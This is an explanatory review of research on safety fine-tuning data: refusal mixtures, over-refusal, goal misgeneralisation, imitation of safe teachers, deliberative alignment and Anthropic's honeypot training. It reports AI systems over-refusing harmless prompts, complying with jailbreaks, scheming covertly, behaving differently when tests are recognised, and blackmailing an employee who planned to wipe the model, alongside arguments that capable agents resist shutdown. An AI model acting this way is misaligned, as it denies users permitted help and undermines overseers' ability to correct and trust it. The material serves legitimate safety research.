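Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, combined the same 4,000 pairs of jailbreak prompts and safe responses with 4,000 to 20,000 general examples, so the safety share fell from 50% to 17%. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture. More general data preserved more of the models' skill but reduced the gain in safety.

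For example, Qwen complied with 40% of the jailbreaks in one test before the training, almost none after training on the safety pairs alone, and 16% when the mixture also had 12,000 general examples. So the effect of 4,000 demonstrations depended heavily on the rest of the mixture. Dilution may explain part of the difference, but the general examples may also have weakened the safety the model started with.

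The general data did not preserve much of the model's skill in that case either. Qwen's score on a maths test fell from 71.2 to 60.4 with safety data alone and to 61.4 with the mixture. Mou and colleagues got a better result from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA and only the 4,000 safety pairs, Qwen complied with 8% of the jailbreaks and scored 70.2 in maths. LoRA worked less well for Mistral 7B, which lost about 6% of its score on a general knowledge test. Even so, the Qwen result suggests that the right share of safety data depends on how a developer trains the model as well as on what is in the mixture.

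Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, ran a similar experiment on a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed, and raised the proportion of general data from 10% to 60% in six steps. With up to 30% general data, the model refused every harmful test prompt. Above that, it refused between 87.5% and 93.8% of them. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at 10% general data to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%.

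The researchers recommend around 40% to 50% general data, but their tests were tiny. They tested each version of the model on 16 harmful prompts and 34 harmless ones, so the rise in over-refusal at the end is only two prompts. They also did only one training run for each setting. The fall in over-refusal from 32.4% to 5.9%, or from eleven prompts to two, is much easier to believe than the exact location of the best mixture.

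Even in the recommended range, refusals made up 42% to 51% of the examples in a short safety stage that followed ordinary SFT on 291,223 examples. The final model's safety stage contained the same 1,539 refusals, which were 44% of that stage but only about 0.5% of all the SFT examples. Before this stage, the model refused roughly 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Afterwards, in a larger test, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

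This strongly supports the claim that a small number of demonstrations can teach refusal to a model that almost never refused before. Menezes and colleagues did not test whether the same 1,539 examples would have worked if mixed into the main SFT data, as a developer with a single SFT stage would have to do.

### How over-refusal arises and how to reduce it

Over-refusal is the most common side effect in these experiments, because a training example links the refusal to the whole prompt, including the harmless parts. In Bianchi and colleagues' data, for instance, a question about burglary became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Asking for a step-by-step guide is harmless in itself, but if most training prompts with that wording end in a refusal, the wording predicts refusal and the model may learn to rely on it. The safety data can't correct this mistake if it contains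 no examples of the model helping with a harmless guide.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls these leftover clues refusal triggers. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract them from harmful training prompts by removing the openly harmful words. In the model's internal representations, the harmless prompts it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered were.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked how likely Qwen2.5-1.5B was to refuse a harmful prompt, a harmless prompt that looked harmful, and an ordinary prompt during fine-tuning, and found that over-refusal appeared early. Training that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt can also make it more likely to refuse any prompt it represents in a similar way. Adding more refusals without examples of harmless prompts being answered may therefore make over-refusal worse.

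A developer can make safety data cause fewer wrongful refusals by changing the responses in it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is a problem, and on both together. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless prompts, whether the safety set had 256 examples or 2,048.

The more common remedy is to add borderline prompts with helpful answers. These prompts share the wording of harmful ones, so the wording no longer predicts a refusal and the model has to use the content of the request. Li and colleagues tested this on their Llama model with the number of examples fixed at 2,400.

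| Training data (2,400 examples) | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Borderline harmless requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests cut over-refusal by about half and lowered safety by 2.3 points. Because the total amount of data stayed the same, the drop in over-refusal came from the change in the mix of data, not from additional training.

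In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) found a more persistent problem when the safety data consisted only of jailbreaks. They took 5,000 jailbreak prompts and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model gave a mix of harmful and safe answers to 2,388 of the prompts. They paired each of these prompts with one of the model's own safe answers, then trained the model on either the hardest half of these pairs or a random half.

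Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. But the model had apparently learned to refuse prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, even harmless ones. Refusals of harmless prompts with elaborate role-play or hypothetical scenarios rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%.

Next, the researchers alternated the same jailbreaks one-to-one with harmless prompts in the same style, each paired with a helpful answer from the model. Refusals of jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts dropped to 30–51%, but the model still refused more harmless prompts than before any of this training. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose by 3.0 points to 5.1% for the hardest half and by 4.8 points to 7.9% for the random half. On a second set of attacks, the version trained on the random half and the harmless prompts complied 4.4% of the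 time, compared with 3.2% for the original model. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, still refused 52–72% of the jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts.

Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of the same trade-off. When they added up to 915 harmless variants of the requests in STAR-1, the proportion of borderline prompts that two models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the proportion of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

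These results affect how much safety data a developer needs. If each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart, the safety set doubles for developers that, like Microsoft AI, count borderline prompts as safety data. It would still be small compared with millions of capability examples. But a developer that shrank the set by keeping only the refusals would probably get a model that scores well on attacks but irritates users by refusing harmless requests.

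### Small models and chat refusals

The main objection is that these experiments mostly tested whether small models refused harmful requests in chat. Most of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the largest, apart from GPT-4.1, had 32 billion. Zhang, He and colleagues used ten safety examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

Model size may be the less serious part of the objection, because large models may well need even fewer demonstrations than small ones to learn when to refuse. The gain from STAR-1 shrank from 54.5 points on the smallest model to 27.7 on the largest, but this was because the larger models were safer to begin with, and the largest still finished with the highest score. The Llama 3 team also found that smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data.

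The argument is harder to extend to agents. A refusal is a short response that looks much the same in every case, and a model can already produce it before any safety training. An agent asked to free space on a full server has to work out which files matter, check before deleting anything, and notice when a command has had an unexpected effect. No opening phrase will elicit that whole sequence. The model also knows from pretraining that people value their backups, and a few demonstrations of caution might be enough to make it act on this knowledge, but none of these experiments tested that. In the study by Gupta, Saha and colleagues, models refused harmful requests in chat and then made unsafe tool calls, which suggests that chat demonstrations alone would not reliably make a model cautious as an agent.

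The small datasets also depended on careful coverage. Wang and colleagues balanced theirs across eight categories of harm and 18 sources. Li and colleagues chose harmful prompts to activate as many different safety-related features as possible. In a comparison using 1,200 prompts, this reduced the rate of unsafe answers to one set of jailbreaks from 19.7% with random selection to 10.0%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset this small may still cover some extreme scenarios poorly.

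A thousand examples can cover eight categories of harmful request quite well, because the correct response to nearly all of them is some form of refusal. But agents work with many combinations of tools, permissions and possible accidents, and the safe action can differ in each. If training on demonstrations from one kind of task does little to make the model safer on others, the number of demonstrations has to grow with the number of kinds of task.

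## The view that safety needs more varied tasks than skill does

Skill may carry over to new tasks more readily than caution, so a model could learn to do an unfamiliar task without learning to do it safely. If this is common, safety demonstrations have to cover more kinds of task than capability examples do. A developer who accepts this view would use the next thousand safety examples for new tools, roles and kinds of accident, even if the model already refuses nearly every harmful request in chat.

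### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

An older and broader version of the argument concerns alignment, which here means that an AI pursues the goals its developers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expected that some AI system would eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far beyond its training, and that the good behaviour it had learned in training would break down at the same time.

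His main reason is that good thinking is much the same across tasks. Many different training tasks reward accurate beliefs and sensible plans, so they all push a model towards the same general abilities. But a capable planner can pursue almost any goal, and Soares saw no comparable force pulling a model's goals towards the ones its developers want. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection gave humans an appetite for food and sex because those appetites led to more descendants. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they kept the appetites and invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

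Soares also thought that greater ability would undermine some trained behaviour, because a more capable agent may work out that it can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. He imagined a company that uses many games and simulations to train AI systems to accept shutdown, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The training works until the systems become much more capable.

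This imaginary company already uses fairly varied safety training, so Soares's argument supports the claim that safety transfers less well than skill but gives little reason to think that more variety would solve the problem. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that overfitting to the training data is not the main obstacle, and that training favours simple solutions, which helps a model's skills carry over but does less for its goals.

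Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. In RL from human feedback, for example, the part that scores responses is often only a small addition to a large model. People also write about their values constantly, so a model learns them in pretraining with almost no extra training. Millidge contrasted this with AI agents' poor performance on long tasks, which has improved a great deal since 2024.

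He added that a model can be conservative, assuming the worst when it is unsure whether an outcome is good. This is better advice for a chatbot than for an agent, which would leave many jobs unfinished if it stopped at every doubtful step.

Soares and Millidge both accept that a capable model can learn what people value, but they disagree about whether it will act on that knowledge. Soares wrote in advance that he would not count correct answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. Millidge acknowledged that he didn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent, and that an agent might learn to exploit weaknesses in the model that scores it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review named after Soares's term for the sudden jump in ability, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it.

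### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

Small experiments can show an AI keeping its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, though they can't settle what would happen with a far more capable AI. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

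They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal there. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent had no reason to distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right" because both always earned the same reward.

The 100,000 training levels had different layouts, which gave the agent the variety that mattered for skill, but the position of the coin, which mattered for the goal, did not vary. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000, the agent pursued it far more reliably. Randomising the coin's position in more levels helped further.

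The skill itself took more than 2,000 levels to learn. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. The numbers from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the networks differed and the 2,000 levels with a moved coin came on top of 98,000 others. Still, the results aren't evidence that a goal needs more varied examples than a skill does. In CoinRun the goal apparently needed fewer, as long as the coin's position varied.

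#### How small the varied share can be

Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between zero and 2%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games, in which a mouse looks for cheese or collects keys to open chests. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

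They also proved a result that helps explain why a small share can fail. Suppose a perfect score is 1, and an agent with the wrong goal scores as well as one with the right goal in 99% of training levels. The agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can leave the wrong goal in place. The same could happen with a small share of safety data, if unsafe behaviour lowers the model's average score very little across the whole mixture.

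Selecting levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's actual score, can get more from rare examples. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on the levels where that goal fails, so selecting for high regret trains it on those levels more often. In the game where the cheese is usually in a corner, agents trained with every version of this method learned the right goal when only 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one.

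In the game with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly. The method also needs some way of producing the rare levels and a correct reward in them. Microsoft AI uses a similar idea when it searches for prompts that its current model handles badly.

#### Choosing what to vary

Even the right kind of variation may not be enough if there is too little of it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with cheese placed at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

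It can also be hard to predict what needs to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. The agents could also pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact but earn no reward. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes also experienced time without monsters, and they learned to switch to apples.

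Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without RL in the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. They showed it ten dialogues about evaluating an expression, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. Gopher handled one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it still asked, "What's 6?"

These failures are fairly easy to fix once the developer knows which two things the model has confused, but the developer of a general-purpose agent may not know. The agent could learn to be careful only with files called "backup", or to ask for approval only in email software, and it would look safe until someone gave it a different job.

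### How the right action changes from task to task

Slutzky and colleagues asked whether safety is harder to carry over to new tasks even when a model has learned it almost perfectly on the training tasks. They compared students of two teachers, one that does tasks safely and one that does them without regard to safety. Each student learned to imitate its teacher on some tasks, and the researchers measured how far it departed from that teacher on tasks it had not seen. Safety here covers risk avoidance, such as keeping out of a banned area, and risk handling, such as coping with a gust of wind.

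Their explanation relies on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply an output can change when the input changes. Here the input is the task and the output is the right way to act. The constant is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of

difference between the right actions ÷ difference between the tasks.

A drone's direct routes to two targets a metre apart are nearly the same. But if a building stands in the way, the safe route to one target may pass it on the left and the safe route to the other on the right. A small change in the task then produces a large change in the safe action.

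A higher constant can mean that a student needs more training tasks. Suppose the tasks differ only in one number between 0 and 1, and the student handles a new task by copying what it learned for the nearest training task. If the constant is 1 and the error must not exceed 0.1, every new task has to be within 0.1 of a training task, so five evenly spaced training tasks are enough. If the constant is 3, the distance must be a third as large, which takes fifteen training tasks. When tasks differ in two such numbers, tripling the constant requires about nine times as many.

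This is a worst case, because a student that spots a pattern may need far fewer tasks. The rule "multiply by 100" has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but a student that assumes the answers lie on a straight line can learn it from two examples.

### The theorem and a worked example

Slutzky and colleagues prove their main result for linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering problem. The state x of a system changes at each step according to

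next state = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. The matrix A determines how the present state carries over to the next step, B how actions affect the state, and D how disturbances do. The controller loses reward when the state is far from zero and when it uses large actions. A matrix Q sets the cost of being away from zero in each direction, and this defines the task. Another matrix, R, sets the cost of actions and stays the same for every task.

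For each Q, the unsafe controller K_unsafe(Q) earns the most reward on average under random disturbances. The safe controller K_safe(Q) does best against the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Theorem 1 compares the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings from task to controller:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [α³ ÷ (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × Lip(K_unsafe).

The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. When ‖A‖ is small, the state quickly returns to zero by itself, and when ‖R⁻¹‖ is large, some actions carry only a small penalty. The theorem assumes that the system is stable by a certain margin. It also assumes that the system's matrices are symmetric and commute, so the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems. The alignment factor α is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the same one-dimensional problem has the strongest carry-over, the most effective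 actions and the smallest penalty on actions. Another, milder condition rules out some cases where A or D has no effect in the relevant dimension.

With ‖B‖ = ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 1, the coefficient in square brackets is 1 ÷ (6‖A‖).

| ‖A‖ | Coefficient | Guarantee for the safe mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 | Its constant is at least 1.67 times the unsafe one |
| 0.2 | 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83 | Its constant is at least 0.83 times the unsafe one |

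The theorem guarantees a gap in the first case but not in the second, where the safe constant could be the smaller one. In this example the coefficient falls to 1 when ‖A‖ is about 0.17, while the stability condition allows ‖A‖ up to about 0.26. So the theorem does not guarantee a gap in roughly the top third of the permitted range.

The coefficient depends on ‖A‖ because the proof compares a lower bound on the safe constant with an upper bound on the unsafe one. The upper bound is 6‖A‖, so it shrinks with ‖A‖. When ‖A‖ is small, disturbances die away almost at once and an ordinary controller hardly has to act, whatever the task. The safe controller still has to prepare for disturbances that keep pushing in the same direction, and the lower bound on its constant stays at 1.

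A coefficient below 1 therefore doesn't settle whether the gap exists, but simulations suggest that it usually does. Slutzky and colleagues estimated both constants in 90 experiments on random systems that didn't have to satisfy the theorem's conditions. The safe mapping consistently had the higher constant.

Even so, a higher constant doesn't always mean a controller is harder to learn. If the safe controller's actions were simply ten times as large as the unsafe controller's, its constant would be ten times as high, but the student's task would be no harder in proportion. The imitation experiments are more informative here because they measure error relative to the size of the teacher's action.

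### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

The table shows the average errors in three settings. For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference from the teacher's action, divided by the squared size of that action and multiplied by 10,000. For customer records, it is the percentage of actions that don't exactly match the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
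|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids risks | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, handles risks | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The quadcopter is a small simulated drone, and each task is to fly to a different target. The students trained on 30 targets and were tested on 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 banned cubes, while the other could withstand a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. All the students imitated their teachers almost perfectly on familiar targets. On new targets, the square roots of the errors give a typical difference from the teacher's action of about 12% and 14% for students of the two safe teachers, and 5% for students of the unsafe one.

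The customer-records experiment is much closer to the work of a language-model agent. The agent uses a web browser to create and update records in customer-management software. Slutzky and colleagues wrote seven safety rules for the agent, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning the user before entering a phone number that doesn't have exactly ten digits. GPT-5.2 served as both the safe and the unsafe teacher, with the rules in its prompt only for the safe version.

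The student was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It learned from 24 kinds of task, and the researchers tested it on six others. On new examples of the familiar tasks, students of the safe and unsafe teachers made almost the same number of errors. On the unfamiliar tasks, the error rose by 9.5 points with the safe teacher and by only 1.2 points with the unsafe one. Six test tasks is few, but the researchers repeated the experiment eight times with different random choices, and the final gap was larger than the two standard deviations added together.

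### From imitation errors to training data

The obvious response to such a gap is to train on more kinds of task, but Slutzky and colleagues never changed the number of training tasks while keeping everything else the same. Their two linear-control experiments offer a rough indication. In the one shown in the table, the students learned from examples of the teacher's actions on 800 tasks, while in the other they learned the controllers directly from 64,000 tasks. The error on new tasks was lower in the second experiment, at 1,266 for the safe teacher's student and 14 for the unsafe teacher's. But the safe teacher's student still did far worse with 64,000 tasks than the unsafe teacher's student did with 800.

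The researchers doubt that more training on a subset of tasks will be enough, and call for "fundamentally different approaches". Their study is therefore better evidence that safety transfers poorly than that a wider range of tasks would solve the problem. Experiments that vary the safety data of language models are a better way to test whether a wider range would help.

It's also unclear how much harm the errors would cause. A drone that stays farther from a banned cube than its teacher did counts as making an error, just like one that flies into the cube. In the customer-records task, a sensible warning in slightly different words is also an error, because the action has to match the teacher's exactly. This exact matching may matter more on new tasks, where the student can't reuse a warning it has memorised.

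The safe teacher took 324 more actions than the unsafe one across 270 runs, or about 12% of its total. Most of these were presumably warnings, so warnings alone could account for much of the 9-point difference on new tasks. The student may have omitted some warnings, which would be a real safety failure, and only worded others differently. The researchers had programs that checked whether an agent followed the rules, but their table reports only how well the students imitated their teachers.

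Another difficulty is that the safe teacher has to do everything the unsafe one does and also meet extra requirements. A teacher that followed equally complicated formatting rules might be just as hard to imitate on new tasks. If so, the need for variety would come from the complexity of the behaviour, whether or not it involved safety, and simple safety rules might need fewer kinds of task than an intricate skill does.

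The experiments are also weak evidence about Millidge's argument, which concerns models already trained on a great deal of human writing. The students in the control and quadcopter settings were small networks without that training. Llama 3.2 had it, but is tiny, at 1 billion parameters. A larger model might already recognise an obviously fake email address, or a due date before the start date, and need only a few demonstrations to learn to warn the user.

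All these students learned by imitation, so they never experienced the consequences of their own mistakes. RL might help, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) used simulated diabetes patients to test eight RL algorithms designed to respect safety limits. The resulting controllers kept the training patients safe but frequently broke the limits with new ones. This doesn't show that safety transfers less well than skill, because keeping a patient's blood glucose within a healthy range was both the task and the main measure of safety.

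### Whether giving the rules would close the gap

In the customer-records experiment, the teacher could read the safety rules in its prompt and had no demonstrations to learn from. The student never saw the rules, so it had to work out from demonstrations why the teacher sometimes stopped to message the user. The quadcopter student similarly received only the drone's state and the target's position, so it could learn where the banned cubes were only from its teacher's routes.

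A written rule could make the problem much simpler. The rule "Warn the user if the phone number doesn't have ten digits" applies in the same way to creating an account and updating a contact, so a student that understood it would not have to learn the right behaviour separately for each task. This fits the researchers' suggestion to find ways of representing tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them.

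Rules would probably help less when the hard part is working out how to follow them. A controller given the rule to prepare for the worst disturbance still has to calculate the right action for each task. If it can't, it has to learn those actions from examples, and the theorem still applies. A 1-billion-parameter model might also have trouble keeping track of seven rules while processing a long web page.

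There is some evidence from robotics that a system can apply a stated constraint to new cases. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a safety filter that receives its constraints in words. The filter handled objects, colours and shapes that were not in its training data with varying success. In a block-stacking task, it scored 82% on one measure when only the colours were new and 72% when the shapes were new too. The new constraints all belonged to families that the filter had trained on, so the generalisation was modest.

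A developer can also use the rules to check an agent's actions as it works. Kwon and colleagues added a shield that predicts how each proposed insulin dose or meal would affect the patient's blood glucose, and steers the controller away from dangerous choices. For two strong algorithms, this increased the time that patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14%, without retraining. But the shield relied on clear medical limits and a model of blood glucose that adapts to each patient. It would be much harder to build one for an agent that handles email, files and servers, where the same action can be harmless in one job and destructive in another.

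The simple experiment missing for the customer-records task is to put the seven rules in the student's prompt during both training and testing, then measure how often the student breaks them on new tasks. If most of the gap disappeared, a developer might do better to train the model on a written specification than to collect demonstrations for every kind of task. If the gap remained, the case for covering many more kinds of task would be much stronger.

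## The view that reasons and principles matter more than the number of demonstrations

A safety demonstration can show only what a model should do, or it can also explain why. Some researchers think the explanation matters more than the number of demonstrations, because a model that has learned the reason for a rule can apply it in situations that no example covers. A developer who agrees would put less effort into collecting refusals and more into improving what each response says.

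A demonstration without reasons can be as ambiguous as the coin's fixed position in CoinRun. Suppose an example shows an agent finding an email about an executive's affair and not using it as leverage. A model could learn from this not to blackmail people, or merely to ignore emails about affairs. The broader lesson should be easier to learn if the response explains that threatening someone is coercion, whatever the secret or the goal.

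### Deliberative alignment and anti-scheming training

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version of this approach, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. In older methods, developers used a written safety policy only to decide which responses to label as good. The model never saw the policy and had to infer it from many examples. OpenAI argued that this used data inefficiently and gave the model a poor sense of the boundaries.

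OpenAI started with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, gave the model a safety-related request, and recorded its reasoning and answer. A second model, which could also read the policy, scored the results, and OpenAI discarded the poor ones. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples. Because the model could no longer read the policy, it had to learn the policy's content and how to apply it. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with RL, using the second model's scores as a reward.

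OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at balancing jailbreak resistance with avoiding over-refusal, and that the training generalised well to out-of-distribution safety scenarios. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, such as reasoning at length before each answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy text contributed.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a closer comparison, in which the researchers fine-tuned Mixtral and Qwen models either on a safety dataset's original responses or on new ones that included reasoning about safety policies. They used jailbreaks only for testing, not in the new training data.

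| Model | Training | Safe responses to jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 51.1% | 1.2% |
| Mixtral | Original responses | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Mixtral | Responses with policy reasoning | 94.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen | None | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen | Original responses | 59.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen | Responses with policy reasoning | 95.4% | 6.4% |

Training on the responses with reasoning transferred much better to jailbreaks. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) similarly observes that models trained on direct refusals do poorly against new kinds of attack. But adding reasoning didn't consistently solve over-refusal. Qwen refused more harmless prompts after training on the responses with reasoning than after training on the original ones.

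These tests all concern harmful requests from users. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, applied deliberative alignment to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The training made covert actions rarer in tests that differed from the training data. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the training's effect weakened only slightly during later RL for capabilities. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 study in warning that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

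### Declining a honeypot with and without ethical reasoning

Anthropic's researchers compared the two kinds of data more directly after Claude 4 models chose blackmail in honeypot evaluations. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee who is about to wipe the model is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the most obvious remedy, training the model on situations like the test.

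Researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the AI declined the unethical option. The average misalignment rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the tests.

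Next, the researchers changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt. They removed these instructions before training. The most effective ones told Claude to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the AI declined. These responses discussed ethics and values more often, and training on them cut the misalignment rate to about 3%.

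The results were similar when the researchers limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. In this experiment, improving the responses reduced misalignment by about 12 points. Increasing the better data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it by another 2 points, to about 1%.

The weaker dataset contained some ethical reasoning. In one of its transcripts, an AI that assesses damage to boats has a chance to sabotage a competing system. It declines partly because sabotage would compromise its integrity, but most of its response is about vessel safety and the competitor's record. In a transcript from the better dataset, an AI considers changing its performance data. It recognizes that this would be falsifying records, recalls that it opposes deception, and plans to challenge an unfair performance measure through proper channels.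 The experiment therefore compares brief ethical reasoning with fuller reasoning.

"Reasoning" here means the explanation in the response itself. For all of these datasets, Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, the private reasoning that Claude can do before it answers.

Training on honeypots also did not reduce misalignment in a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used this kind of data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Anthropic's researchers see this as a reason to avoid training on situations that resemble a test, because a model may then pass the test while still misbehaving in other situations.

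### Advice to people facing a dilemma

The alternative was a set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks for advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number, because the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. It then asks what caused an earlier automated outage and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

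Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the honeypot rate to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The model trained on the advice also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the honeypot result, because the model learned from conversations about what other people should do, while the tests measured its own behaviour.

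The researchers made the advice data with a pipeline in which Claude did nearly all the writing:

1. Claude received the constitution and a summary of the problem, which was that models would take extreme action to advance their own interests. It listed the relevant principles and devised situations to test them.
2. It wrote a system prompt and a user's message for each situation.
3. It reviewed and rewrote these prompts to make them more realistic. For example, real users seldom introduce themselves by name or explain all the background.
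4. It answered each prompt with instructions to follow the relevant part of the constitution.
5. A fresh instance of Claude read the conversation alongside that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely.

The researchers then left out individual steps to see which mattered.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
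| Honeypots declined, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots declined with fuller ethical reasoning, about 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice without the rewritten prompts | 2% |
| Advice without the rewritten answers | 19% |

Without the final rewrite, the advice data was almost useless. The unrevised answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution and presumably gave reasons too, so advice with reasons was not enough on its own. The rewrite made the difference, perhaps by giving the answers better reasons, a more consistent character or fewer small lapses. The ablation is strong evidence that the content of safety data can matter more than its amount, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

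Kutasov and colleagues also lowered misalignment by training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and by adding unused tools to RL environments. They conclude that teaching principles together with demonstrations works best.

### A model that writes its own dilemmas

A team from Apple and Johns Hopkins University found a similar effect without Anthropic's models. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen 3.6-27B create its own safety data, judge its own answers and learn from the best ones. They gave it a model spec, adapted from Anthropic's constitution and an earlier research spec, and a list of 12 subject areas and three sources of danger: a malicious user, malicious instructions in material the model reads, and a temptation for the model itself to misbehave.

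Qwen wrote 935 brief scenarios and developed them into pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether someone has authorised an action. This makes it harder for the model to rely on superficial clues, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Qwen also wrote a rubric for each prompt, listing what a good response should do.

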